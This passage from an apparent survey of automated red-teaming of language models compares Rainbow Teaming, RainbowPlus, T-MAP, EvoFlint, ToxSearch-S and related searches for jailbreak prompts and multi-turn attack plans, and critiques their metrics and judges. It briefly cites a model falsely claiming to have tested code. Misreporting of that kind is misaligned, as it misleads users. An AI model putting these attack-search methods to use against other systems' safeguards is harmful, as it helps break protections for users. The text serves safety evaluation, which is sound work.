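Borrowing between cells has a cost, however. The grid limits each cell to one prompt, but it doesn't limit how many cells one family can occupy. The similarity filter is there to prevent this, and Samvelyan and colleagues tested what happened without it:

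| | Success rate | Overlap in wording between stored prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells with small changes, which is the premature convergence that Rainbow Teaming was designed to prevent. Judged by the number of successful cells, the resulting archive would look better than the one built with the filter, although it contained much less variety.

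### Fine-tuning on the results

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts to make a model more resistant to attack. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and got 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The training cut the success rate of those 300 prompts from 92% to 0.3% and hardly changed the model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

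The 300 test prompts resembled the training prompts because they came from the same search, with the same grid and target. When the researchers ran the search again on the repaired model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded, down from 92% but well above what the first test had suggested. A model's resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a new search.

### Ruby Teaming: a memory for each cell

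Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt as soon as a better one replaces it. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of its last three successful changes, together with a language model's comments on how well each prompt worked. The model that writes new prompts for a cell is given this record. Successive prompts in a cell can descend from unrelated parents, so the record does not necessarily follow a single lineage.

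On Llama 2-chat 7B, the success rate reached 74%, compared with 54% for the researchers' own version of Rainbow Teaming. They describe this as 20% higher, but the gain is 20 percentage points, or 37% in relative terms. Their version was much weaker than the original system, whose results they could not reproduce. They attribute this mainly to using a model a tenth of the size to write the prompts.

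Shannon evenness rose from 0.89 to 0.95 and the Simpson index from 0.87 to 0.90. Toh and colleagues calculated both from the success rates in 11 risk categories, so they measure how evenly successes were spread across those categories, not how much the prompts differed. Most of the gain in evenness came from one category, specialised advice, where the baseline never succeeded and Ruby Teaming succeeded 70% of the time. If Ruby Teaming had also never succeeded there, its evenness would have been 0.91.

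It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the memory. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 62% with a memory of two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. Keeping a fourth old prompt may do harm, but a drop that large could also be noise, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

### RainbowPlus: several prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) addresses the other loss in a grid, which discards good prompts because each cell holds only one. It replaces the pairwise comparison with a score, the judge's estimated probability that a response is unsafe, and keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. In the example grid, it would keep both role-play insults.

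After 1,000 rounds against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus had stored an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The diversity score, which is 1 minus the overlap in wording, was 0.84 for both. However, Dang and colleagues calculated the RainbowPlus score from only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too long. The score therefore doesn't measure variety among the other 10,000 or so prompts, which could be near-copies.

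The success rates have a similar problem, because the comparison gave each system the same number of rounds, but RainbowPlus writes 20 candidates per round and the original Rainbow Teaming design writes one. On one set of starting prompts, 95.6% of the best RainbowPlus prompts worked against Ministral-8B, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. The Rainbow Teaming baseline also had very low success rates on some models, such as 3% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B, probably in part because a small model wrote its prompts.

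Keeping more prompts per cell gives a safety team more training examples but doesn't increase coverage of the grid, which still has 100 cells.

### Does a prompt belong in its cell?

Rainbow Teaming uses a language model to generate a prompt for a chosen risk category and attack style, then stores the prompt in that cell of the grid without checking that it fits. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this deliberately because a classifier doing the check would make mistakes, but the language model can make mistakes too. If it is asked for a role-play prompt about fraud, it might leave out the role play or write about another crime, and the grid would still show that cell as filled.

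*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* sorts prompts into a grid by their actual risk category and attack style. The grid has 14 categories and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. Llama Guard determines the category from the prompt and the target's response, and a general-purpose language model determines the style from the prompt.

The system uses reinforcement learning to train four attacking models, each responsible for some of the styles. It asks an attacker for a particular cell and calculates the reward as:

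reward = P(category) × P(style) × harm

P(category) and P(style) are the judges' probabilities that the attack has the requested category and style, and harm is the probability that the response is unsafe. Suppose the requested attack is a leak of private data through role play. One attack gets a harm score of 0.9 and a category probability of 0.9, but a style probability of only 0.1, so its reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Another attack has a harm score of 0.6 but scores 0.9 on both category and style, so its reward is 0.486, six times as much. The system still stores the first attack, in the cell that matches its own category and style.

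The experiments compared this system with the two earlier grids and with two forms of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE rewards an attacker only for harm. To encourage diversity, GFlowNets trains an attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which makes the attacker less likely to settle on a single prompt. The table shows the share of cells that contained a prompt, according to the judges.

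| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Attacker trained on labelled examples only | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Full system | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Rainbow Teaming is designed to put a prompt in every cell, but between 34% and 60% of the cells were empty when the judges decided where its prompts belonged. Some of this may be the judges' error. The grid also holds only one prompt per cell, so it has no replacement when a prompt belongs elsewhere, while a trained attacker can keep generating more. Even so, a gap this large suggests that asking for a particular kind of prompt doesn't reliably produce one.

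GFlowNets covered more of the grid than REINFORCE on every target, so seeking varied prompts also produced more varied categories and styles. But an attacker trained on labelled examples to write prompts for a requested cell, without reinforcement learning, did at least as well. Telling the attacker which category and style to use was therefore about as useful as rewarding variety in general.

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming is less fair, because both started from a raw set of harmful requests, while the trained attackers started from a version of that set that another attack method had already improved.

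The full system also trained on the same judges that were later used to count its cells, so it could have learned their quirks. To check this, the researchers had a different language model relabel the styles and recalculated the QD score, here the sum of the harm scores over all cells. The full system's score fell by 2% to 10% but was still 25% to 34% higher than GFlowNets' score. The researchers did not include Rainbow Teaming or Ruby Teaming in this check.

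On Llama-3.1-8B, the responses in the full system's archive were also more harmful on average than those in Rainbow Teaming's. The full system filled about 148 cells with a total harm score of 102, an average of 0.69 per cell, compared with 0.52 for Rainbow Teaming.

### T-MAP: completed actions and weak successes

The difference between filling a cell and finding a failure matters even more for AI agents that can send messages, run code or change files. An agent may agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out. *T-MAP* therefore grades each attempt by what the agent did:

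- **Level 0:** The agent refuses and uses no tools.
- **Level 1:** It tries to use a tool, but the attempt ends in an error.
- **Level 2:** It completes part of the harmful task, such as gathering information, but misses a critical step. This is a weak success.
- **Level 3:** It completes the harmful task.

The grid has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. The search ran in five environments, each with a different set of tools and a limit of 300 prompts. The main target was an agent built on GPT-5-mini. One baseline, standard evolution, followed Rainbow Teaming's approach and rewrote prompts without analyzing how the agent had used its tools.

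Both methods had a prompt in all 64 cells, so both had full coverage by the loosest definition. The table shows how many cells count as covered under stricter definitions in two of the environments.

| Environment | Search | Cells with a prompt | Agent tried to use a tool | Agent completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Standard evolution | 64 | 51 | 7 |
| Email | T-MAP | 64 | 58 | 30 |
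| Web browser | Standard evolution | 64 | 38 | 2 |
| Web browser | T-MAP | 64 | 50 | 24 |

The baseline's coverage of the web-browser grid is 100%, 59% or 3%, depending on how successful an attack must be for its cell to count as covered. The baseline got past refusals, but most of the attacks it found were only weak successes. Across all five environments, standard evolution completed the harmful task in 32.5% of cells and T-MAP in 57.8%. The gap was smallest in the environment for running code, where standard evolution completed the task in 31 cells and T-MAP in 36, a difference that chance could explain.

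T-MAP did better because it learned from the record of tool use. A language model examines why the parent prompt worked and why the destination's current prompt failed. The system also counts how often each step from one tool to the next has succeeded. Removing these counts lowered the share of completed tasks from 58% to 46%, and removing the language model's diagnosis lowered it to 50%. An agent's tool calls partly substitute for the record of executed code that guides software fuzzers and that GPTFuzzer lacked.

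The tool calls also provide a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on the grid. *T-MAP* warns that an attacker could fill most of the cells by presenting the same sequence of actions in different styles, so the researchers counted the distinct sequences that completed a harmful task. T-MAP found an average of 21.8 per environment, and standard evolution found 12.8. T-MAP's average of 57.8% corresponds to 37 successful cells, so many of those cells must have shared a sequence. By this measure, the grid considerably overstated the variety of the results.

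### What a filled cell measures

Mitra's 2026 search used a grid that describes only the attack. Its three axes, each divided into six, are strategy (such as role play or an appeal to authority), encoding (from plain language to simple ciphers) and prompt length. Every prompt contained the same placeholder request for help with something harmful but unspecified. The archive can therefore show which forms of attack got past a refusal, but not which kinds of harm the model would assist with.

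The search filled 36 of the 216 cells (17%) and reached no new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Some cells may be impossible to fill, because the strategy and the encoding largely determine a prompt's length. Mouret and Clune define coverage as the share of fillable cells that a search fills. By that definition, if only 72 cells were fillable, the search would have covered 50%.

Adding or removing an axis also changes the coverage. Mitra's conference abstract mentions only strategy and encoding, which would make a grid of 36 combinations. The search found at least 10 of these for each model, so it would have covered at least about 28% of the smaller grid.

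The number of successes counted depends on the judge and the threshold. Samvelyan and colleagues tried Rainbow Teaming on 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard classified 41 of them as successes, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 7. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automated judge marked every cell as a success for all four targets, while human experts put the success rate between 80% and 94%. Mitra's judge misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 responses, mostly by recording ambiguous answers as refusals.

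A single cell can also cover many different harms. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, the category of non-violent crimes includes fraud, arson, drug offences and hacking. One successful prompt about fraud fills the cell for its style, and the grid then looks the same whether or not the target would also help with hacking. The researchers acknowledge that a different list of styles could change the scores, and leave a systematic test of this to future work.

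Failures that fit none of the 14 risk categories don't appear in the grid. For example, if a model tells its user that it has tested a piece of code when it hasn't, the classifier would probably call the response safe, because no category covers this. New attack styles don't appear either, because the style judge has to label every attack as one of the 11 listed styles.

Coverage is therefore the share of cells in the designer's grid that meet the designer's threshold. That is enough for some purposes, such as when a company with a written policy on 10 kinds of harm needs to know whether its model breaks that policy. A grid makes it hard for a search to neglect any of the 10. But a search that fills every cell, even if it were mathematically guaranteed to do so, can still miss any number of failures outside the grid.

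Enlarging the grid has limited benefit because each new axis multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer attempts for each. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 rounds allowed an average of 20 attempts for each of its 100 cells. With the same number of rounds, adding 10 languages as a third axis would leave an average of two. EvoFlint measures how far apart candidates are instead of using fixed cells, but someone still has to choose what to measure. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list the hand-picked categories as a limitation and suggest that future systems could discover categories automatically.

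An easier but partial remedy is to add a "none of these" label for the judge and have people review the outputs that receive it. This would catch only the unlisted failures that the search produces, and there may not be many because the search always targets one of 100 listed combinations.

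## EvoFlint: novelty search over conversation strategies

EvoFlint keeps a fixed list of risk categories, as Rainbow Teaming does, but has no list of attack styles. Within each category, it compares candidates by how much their descriptions differ in meaning. Each candidate is a plan for a whole conversation instead of a single prompt, because a model that refuses a harmful request in one message may comply when a user works up to it gradually.

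Reinforce Labs built EvoFlint, published the method at a workshop of KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, and offers to run it on open models that people submit. Qiao and colleagues call it the first quality-diversity system for multi-turn attacks. *T-MAP* also searched for long sequences of actions, but its candidates were single prompts, so the claim seems right in a narrow sense.

### A plan as something to vary

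A plan is an ordered list of phases. Each phase has an objective in plain language, a limit on the number of turns and sometimes guidance on moving to the next phase. An attacking language model writes the messages in response to the target's latest reply. The plan also has blanks, such as the topic and the role the attacker plays, which a language model fills in for each harmful goal, so one plan can serve many goals in the same category.

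The search can change the number, order, length and objectives of the phases. Qiao and colleagues chose this level of detail because an attacker with a single instruction tends to drift from its strategy, while a full script is brittle and easy for the target to recognise. EvoFlint makes new plans in four ways:

- **Targeted mutation (35%):** A language model reads the parent's scores and full transcripts, works out where the conversation went wrong and revises the plan.
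- **Free mutation (35%):** It varies the parent without seeing any results.
- **Crossover (20%):** It combines phases from two parents.
- **Genesis (10%):** It writes a plan from scratch for the risk category.

In the main experiment, the search ran for five generations. Each generation produced 15 new plans per category and tested each plan in three conversations of up to 10 turns. A conversation ended early if the target refused three times in a row or clearly met the attacker's goal.

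### Counting near-misses

Each plan has two fitness scores. The success rate is the share of its test conversations that end in a policy violation. Peak severity is the highest severity of any response in those conversations. The judge, GPT-4o, grades every response from 1 to 5, and EvoFlint converts the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

The following invented plans had three conversations each. The example treats a grade of 4 or 5 as a violation.

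| Plan | Highest grade in each conversation | Success rate | Peak severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Q | 1, 3, 1 | 0% | 0.50 |
| R | 4, 4, 4 | 100% | 0.75 |
| S | 1, 1, 5 | 33% | 1 |

If only the success rate counted, P and Q would tie at zero and the search would not favor Q. Peak severity ranks Q higher, so the search can build on it. If a variant of Q then reaches a grade of 4, the search can build on that variant too. It can therefore improve in small steps instead of having to find a complete success by luck.

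EvoFlint uses Pareto ranking instead of adding the two scores together. One plan outranks another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. R and S both outrank Q, but neither outranks the other, so the search can keep both a plan that reliably causes moderate failures and one that occasionally causes a severe failure.

Peak severity is the maximum of up to 30 grades, so a single mistakenly high grade can raise it. Partial compliance could also be a dead end like those in the maze. EvoFlint records each plan's ancestry, so Qiao and colleagues could have checked whether near-misses had more successful descendants, but they report no such analysis.

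### Novelty and local competition

The archive has one cell for each of six risk categories, and each cell holds up to 15 plans. A plan enters a cell if it has a good combination of novelty and rank relative to its nearest neighbours there. Novelty is the score from the maze experiments, here the average distance between the embedding of the plan's description and those of its neighbours. Rank is the plan's position among the same neighbours on success rate and peak severity.

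EvoFlint admits a plan unless one already in the cell outranks it on this pair of scores. If this puts the cell over its limit, EvoFlint removes the plan with the lowest combined rank.

In a simplified example, a plan's description is a position on a line, fitness is a single number, and each plan has two nearest neighbours. The local score is the number of neighbours with lower fitness, as in Lehman and Stanley (2011). The cell has room for four plans and already holds A, B, C and D.

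| Plan | Position | Fitness | Novelty | Neighbours outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 0.85 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 0.20 | 17 | 0 |
| X (new) | 13 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Y (new) | 24 | 0.40 | 8 | 1 |

The search rejects X, a near-copy of B and C, because every plan in the cell is more novel and outscores at least as many neighbours. It accepts Y, even though Y has a much lower fitness than X. D is more novel than Y but outscores neither of its own neighbours, and A outscores more neighbours than Y does but is less novel.

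The cell now has five plans, so the search has to remove one. It removes B, because B is the least novel and outscores neither neighbour. Y has replaced a plan with twice its fitness. Keeping the four fittest plans would have left A, B, C and X, which are all nearly the same.

Local competition is useful when some kinds of candidate can never score as well as others. Among Lehman and Stanley's virtual animals, the farthest distance traveled varied by several orders of magnitude between body types, so a single ranking would have ruled out many body types no matter how well they used their shape.

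How local the competition is in EvoFlint is less clear, because Qiao and colleagues don't give the number of neighbours they used. Lehman and Stanley used 15 in a population of 1,000. EvoFlint's final archive for GPT-4o held 39 plans, with only 4 to 10 in each cell. In a cell of four, three neighbours would include every other plan, so the competition would cover the whole category.

Novelty also depends on the plan's description rather than the target's behavior, so rewording an old plan can make it look new. The search compares plans only with those currently in the cell, so it could return to strategies it has dropped.

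### A memory shared by all lineages

After each generation, a language model reads the conversations and writes one to three observations about the target, such as which kinds of approach it tends to refuse. EvoFlint uses the best observations when it fills in the blanks in plans, revises plans and writes new ones. An observation's score depends on whether the population's results improve in the next generation. When the memory is full, EvoFlint deletes low-scoring observations.

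Unlike inherited credit, a shared observation is available to every family, and it affects how the search writes new plans rather than which parents it picks. If the target refuses an approach tried in one family, the search can avoid that approach in the others. EvoFlint gives ancestors no credit for their descendants' success, so a plan with excellent descendants keeps its place only if its own scores justify it.

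The memory also has a credit-assignment problem. If results improve, every observation used in that generation can look helpful, even if the improvement came from a lucky crossover. This resembles the hitchhiking that Whitacre and colleagues tried to remove. In a run of five generations, an observation from the first generation can be tested in at most four later ones.

Sharing could also reduce variety, because families that receive the same advice may converge on the same approach. Qiao and colleagues did not run EvoFlint without its memory, so the memory's effect on success or variety is unknown.

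### Results on HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard list of 510 harmful behaviours for comparing red-teaming methods. Qiao and colleagues used 159 text behaviours from its test set. They counted a behaviour as broken if the judge gave the top grade.

Of the six methods compared with EvoFlint, X-Teaming (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) performed best on average. It writes new conversation plans for each behaviour and revises messages that make the target less compliant.

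| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% | 18.2 |
| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% | 28.1 |

EvoFlint had the highest success rate on every target, but the paper overstates its lead. It claims a gap of more than 28 points over "any non-search baseline on every target", while the gaps over X-Teaming are 15.6 points on Claude and 18.2 on Qwen. The claim fails even without X-Teaming, because ActorAttack, another conversational method, scored 14.5% on Claude, 21.3 points behind EvoFlint. The paper also says the gap is widest on the hardest targets, but in percentage points it is narrowest on Claude, the hardest of the four.

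Some of the comparisons are incomplete. X-Teaming finished only 94 of the 159 behaviours on Claude and 155 on GPT-5.4. On Claude it succeeded on 19 of those 94, while EvoFlint succeeded on 57 of 159. To match EvoFlint, X-Teaming would have had to succeed on 38 of the remaining 65, or 58%, so EvoFlint's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The other five methods ran on Qwen3.5-27B instead of Qwen3-32B, so only X-Teaming can be validly compared with EvoFlint on Qwen3-32B.

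### What produced the gain?

The X-Teaming baseline may have been weaker than the original system. Rahman and colleagues reported a 94.3% success rate on GPT-4o, compared with 62.3% in the EvoFlint paper. Qiao and colleagues attribute X-Teaming's lower average to newer and more robust targets, but that doesn't explain the drop on GPT-4o, which both teams tested. The difference in attacking models may be part of the reason. Qiao and colleagues used a version of Gemma 3 27B modified to stop it refusing, while Rahman and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-32B, with GPT-4o as the planner. EvoFlint's lead over the original X-Teaming result on GPT-4o is 4.4 points, or seven behaviours.

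Search effort also differed. EvoFlint's settings allow 1,350 search conversations per target (six categories × five generations × 15 plans × three conversations), in addition to the final test. X-Teaming's standard setting allows 10 plans per behaviour, with no earlier search. Qiao and colleagues don't report the total number of conversations or the cost for each system.

More attempts can raise success rates considerably without evolution. Rahman and colleagues increased X-Teaming's success rate against a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B from 70.7% to 97.6% by allowing 40 plans instead of 10. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests, a higher rate than an earlier study reported for many specialised attacks.

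Qiao and colleagues think the gain comes from reusing plans across behaviours, while the other methods start from scratch on each one. That is plausible, but they don't say which behaviours they used to evolve the plans. HarmBench reserves 100 behaviours for development and forbids tuning an attack on the test set. If EvoFlint's plans were evolved on the same 159 behaviours used for the final score, part of its advantage would come from tuning on the test set.

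No experiment isolates the effect of novelty search, near-miss scoring or the shared memory. EvoFlint also starts with plans based on published attacks, which may account for some of its success. Testing those starting plans over the same number of conversations, without evolving them, would show how much the search adds.

Lehman and Stanley's experiment with virtual animals is still the better evidence for local competition. But the version with local competition also rewarded genetic variety locally instead of across the whole population, so the comparison changed two things at once.

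The same GPT-4o judge guided the search and decided the final scores. Mazeika and colleagues warn that scoring a method with the measure it optimises can lead to substantial gaming. Rahman and colleagues found that, on X-Teaming's attacks, the judge agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 69% of the time. Those rates may not hold for EvoFlint, because five generations of selection could favour plans that exploit the judge's mistakes.

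Reinforce Labs has also published a small comparison with human labels. On chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons risks, 80% of EvoFlint's 20 conversations succeeded, compared with 25% of 20 from GOAT, another conversational method. On self-harm, the figures were 55% and 25%. The approximate 95% interval for the self-harm difference runs from 1 to 59 points, and the two systems' risk categories did not match exactly. The result suggests that many of EvoFlint's successes are real, but it does not show which part of the system produced them.

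It is also unclear how varied those successes are. Qiao and colleagues planned to examine whether the conversations differed in wording and structure, but they report no diversity scores. Some of the 39 plans in the GPT-4o archive may produce the same kind of failure.

### A cell that reads 0%

EvoFlint's results by risk category are more useful to a safety team than the averages. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 91% of the cybercrime behaviours, 9% of those involving other illegal activities and none involving chemical or biological risks. Qiao and colleagues write that Claude "perfectly defends" this last category, but they are more careful when discussing limitations. There they call Claude's safety training the most likely explanation and leave open whether more generations or different starting plans would change the result.

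The EvoFlint paper doesn't say how many behaviours are in the chemical and biological risks category, but the number can be worked out from Rahman and colleagues' results on the same benchmark. Their success rates for the category include 57.9%, 84.2% and 94.7%, which correspond to 11, 16 and 18 out of 19, so the 0% means 0 of 19. The same method gives 27, 47, 17, 33 and 16 behaviours for the other five categories, for a total of 159 across all six.

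The search behind that figure was also fairly small. It ran five generations of 15 plans with three conversations per plan, or 225 conversations in this category, plus those used to test the starting plans. The paper doesn't report the size of Claude's final archive. If this cell held 4 to 10 plans, as the cells for GPT-4o did, testing each plan once on every behaviour would add 76 to 190 conversations. All these conversations came from one run with one attacking model, and many of the plans were related, so the conversations provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

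The zero is still evidence that Claude resisted this search better than the other targets did. EvoFlint broke 9 of the 19 behaviours on GPT-5.4 and all 19 on GPT-4o, so it could produce working plans in this category. The cell also differs from the blanks in Mitra's grid, which marked combinations the search had never tried.

But the result doesn't show that Claude is safe in this category. Even if the 19 behaviours were a random sample of such requests, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. X-Teaming succeeded on all 19 against an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 50 plans per behaviour. Claude may have become much harder to break since then, or EvoFlint may have been a weaker test. Running the same search on both models would help separate these explanations.

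The 0% could also hide near-misses, because only the judge's top grade counted. If Claude refused every request outright, peak severity would be close to zero for every plan and would have given the search nothing to guide it. If some responses reached a grade of 3 or 4, a longer search might have succeeded. EvoFlint calculates peak severity for every plan, so reporting the highest value in this cell would show which happened.

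The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes the share of attempts that succeeded from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still break the model in most scenarios. The model did better on chemical and biological risks, where fewer than half of the scenarios were breakable.

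*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state what counts as success and whether a percentage refers to individual answers or to requests with at least one success in several tries. A fuller entry for this cell than 0% would be "0 of 19 behaviours broken at the top grade, after about 225 search conversations with one attacking model", along with the peak severity and the number of attempts per behaviour in the final test.

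## ToxSearch-S: fitness sharing, species and premature convergence

EvoFlint and the grid-based systems depend on a predefined list of risk categories. Two older methods for keeping a population varied need only a measure of how similar two candidates are. Fitness sharing lowers the scores of candidates that have many close neighbours, while speciation sorts similar candidates into groups and picks parents by group. ToxSearch-S, a red-teaming system from 2026, uses speciation. The ToxSearch-S paper compares several ways of forming the groups, and its experiments are among the best evidence on how a population of prompts loses variety.

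### Fitness sharing

Goldberg and Richardson (1987), in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization*, developed fitness sharing for problems with several good solutions, where an ordinary evolutionary search tends to end up with only one. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, compare the method to animals competing for food. Each region of the search space has a limited amount of fitness to share, so the more candidates it contains, the less each one gets.

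The search divides a candidate's score by its niche count, which is the sum of its similarities to every member of the population:

shared score of i = score of i / [s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, N)]

Here N is the population size and s(i, j) is the similarity between candidates i and j. In the most common version, similarity falls in a straight line from 1 for identical candidates to 0 at a set radius:

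s(i, j) = 1 − (distance between i and j) / radius, or 0 if the distance exceeds the radius

The sum includes the candidate itself, so a candidate with no neighbours has a niche count of 1 and keeps its full score.

Suppose a population has five prompts. Four are versions of one prompt that draws out insults. Each scores 0.9, and any two are 0.05 apart. The fifth prompt draws out private data, scores 0.4 and is 0.4 away from the others. With a radius of 0.2, an insult prompt has a similarity of 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75 to each of the other three. Its niche count is 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25, so its shared score is 0.9 / 3.25 = 0.28. The fifth prompt's score stays at 0.4, which is now the highest in the population.

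The next table shows how much this depends on the radius, if the search picks parents in proportion to their shared scores.

| Radius | Shared score of each insult prompt | Shared score of the isolated prompt | Chance of picking the isolated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (same as no sharing) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 13% |

If the radius is too small, the four insult prompts don't count as neighbours. If it is too large, the isolated prompt loses most of its score because dissimilar prompts count as its neighbours.

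With a suitable radius, sharing limits how much a family gains by growing. At a radius of 0.2, the insult prompts' combined shared score stays below 1.2 no matter how many more are added at the same spacing, so the isolated prompt always has at least a 25% chance of selection. Without sharing, 40 insult prompts would reduce that chance to about 1%.

Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the method's major flaw. To set it well, the designer has to know how far apart the good solutions are, which is usually part of what the search is meant to discover. A single radius also assumes that the solutions are about equally far apart. According to Smith, earlier researchers had worked out the niche size by hand for simple test problems. Some problems tolerate a poor guess. *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm* shows populations settling around multiple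 peaks of a test function with radii of both 0.01 and 0.1, even though the peaks are unevenly spaced. But the researchers already knew where the peaks were, so they could check whether the radius had worked.

The time spent comparing every pair of candidates matters less. Sareni and Krähenbühl note that fitness sharing adds little to the running time when scoring a candidate is the slow part, and in red teaming each score requires at least one response from a language model.

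### Sharing and speciation compared

A literature search found no red-teaming system that uses fitness sharing in the strict sense. Shelar and Desell cite fitness sharing as background to ToxSearch-S but don't use it. The most similar mechanism is the rarity bonus in *AlphaPetri*, which penalises crowding much less in a large population.

Fitness sharing does work with language models in other fields. *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026) describes a search in which a language model writes test problems for optimisation software. In runs with two models, sharing increased the distances between problems and their nearest neighbours, especially for GPT-5-nano. The researchers based similarity on measured properties of the problems instead of the wording of the code. A red-teaming version could similarly compare the target's responses.

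Fitness sharing changes the scores but lets any candidate become a parent, whereas speciation can leave the scores unchanged and restrict which candidates become parents and which ones they are paired with. In the example, a search that first picked one of the two groups at random and then a prompt within it would choose the isolated prompt half of the time, regardless of its score. Some searches combine the two methods, including NEAT, which was used in the maze experiments.

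Restricting pairings also has a practical benefit. Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that crossing candidates from different niches often produces poor offspring. For example, merging a prompt about fraud with one about medical advice may produce a prompt that works for neither topic.

### From ToxSearch to ToxSearch-S

Shelar and Desell's *ToxSearch*, the first version of the system, had no species. It evolved questions that lead a target to write toxic text, and used the toxicity score from Perspective, a Google service for rating comments, as fitness. Early versions kept a fixed number of prompts, and the population quickly converged on a single topic and the search failed to find toxic responses. This is a first-hand report of premature convergence in a red-teaming system, though the paper gives no figures for it.

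They responded by letting the population grow and tying the threshold for staying in it to the best score so far. A prompt counts as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best, and the search removes it if it scores 3% of the best or less. A prompt on a less successful topic can therefore stay elite as long as it meets the 70% threshold, whereas near-copies from one successful topic could fill a fixed number of elite places.

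ToxSearch-S adds species. In its original form, each species has a leader, which is its fittest member, and the search handles new prompts as follows:

1. It takes the fittest new prompt first and finds the nearest leader.
2. If that leader is within a set distance, the prompt joins its species, and becomes the new leader if it has a higher score.
3. If no leader is close enough, the prompt goes into a reserve pool, where it can help found a new species when similar prompts turn up.
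4. The search merges species whose leaders are very close and keeps only the 25 fittest members of each species. The rest can no longer become parents.
5. It freezes a species that has supplied parents seven times in a row without improving its own best score. A frozen species stays in the population but supplies no more parents.

ToxSearch-S freezes a species based on what its offspring achieve, which resembles inherited credit, but it counts only offspring that stay in the species. Successful prompts that differ enough to join or found other species do nothing to keep the parent species active. The search could therefore freeze the stepping stones that inherited credit is supposed to protect.

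By default, the search takes two parents from one randomly chosen species, so a species of three prompts is as likely to supply them as one of 25. In the November version, two other rules can apply after the first five generations. If average fitness has been flat or falling, the search takes three parents from the best species, including its best prompt. If the best score hasn't improved for five generations, it takes one parent from each of three random species. In Shelar and Desell's formula, the first of these two rules has priority when both conditions hold, so a stuck search may concentrate on one species when it should be exploring others.

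### The June comparison

In a promising early test of ToxSearch-S, Shelar and Desell ran the search five times with species and five times without. The highest toxicity in any run was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without.

A larger experiment in June did not confirm this. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* compared ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus, which Dang and colleagues built around a grid with several prompts per cell. Each system had seven runs of about 1,000 evaluations. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal, adjusted for the number of comparisons. By convention, p below 0.05 is significant.

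| Measure | ToxSearch-S against ToxSearch | ToxSearch-S against RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity reached | Lower (p = 0.19) | Lower (p = 0.17) |
| Best toxicity so far, summed over the run | Lower (p = 0.035) | Lower (p = 0.033) |
| Average distance between the 50 most toxic prompts | Higher (p = 0.13) | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| Number of clusters among those 50 prompts | Higher (p = 0.14) | Higher (p = 0.046) |

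ToxSearch-S differed significantly from ToxSearch only in taking longer to find toxic responses. The paper describes this as lower "search pressure", but for a red team it means slower progress. Adding species did not reliably improve either measure of diversity. ToxSearch-S did produce significantly more clusters than RainbowPlus, but those two systems differ in many ways besides species. Seven runs could easily miss a real effect, though, and the paper suggests that 1,000 evaluations may be too few for species to mature.

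The cluster count is also a strange measure of diversity, because the software counts a cluster only where at least three prompts lie close together. Fifty near-copies would form one cluster and ten groups of five similar prompts would form ten, but fifty prompts with nothing in common would form none. RainbowPlus may have had fewer clusters because its prompts were more varied. Its average distance was higher in every run than in any run of the other two systems.

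### The November experiment

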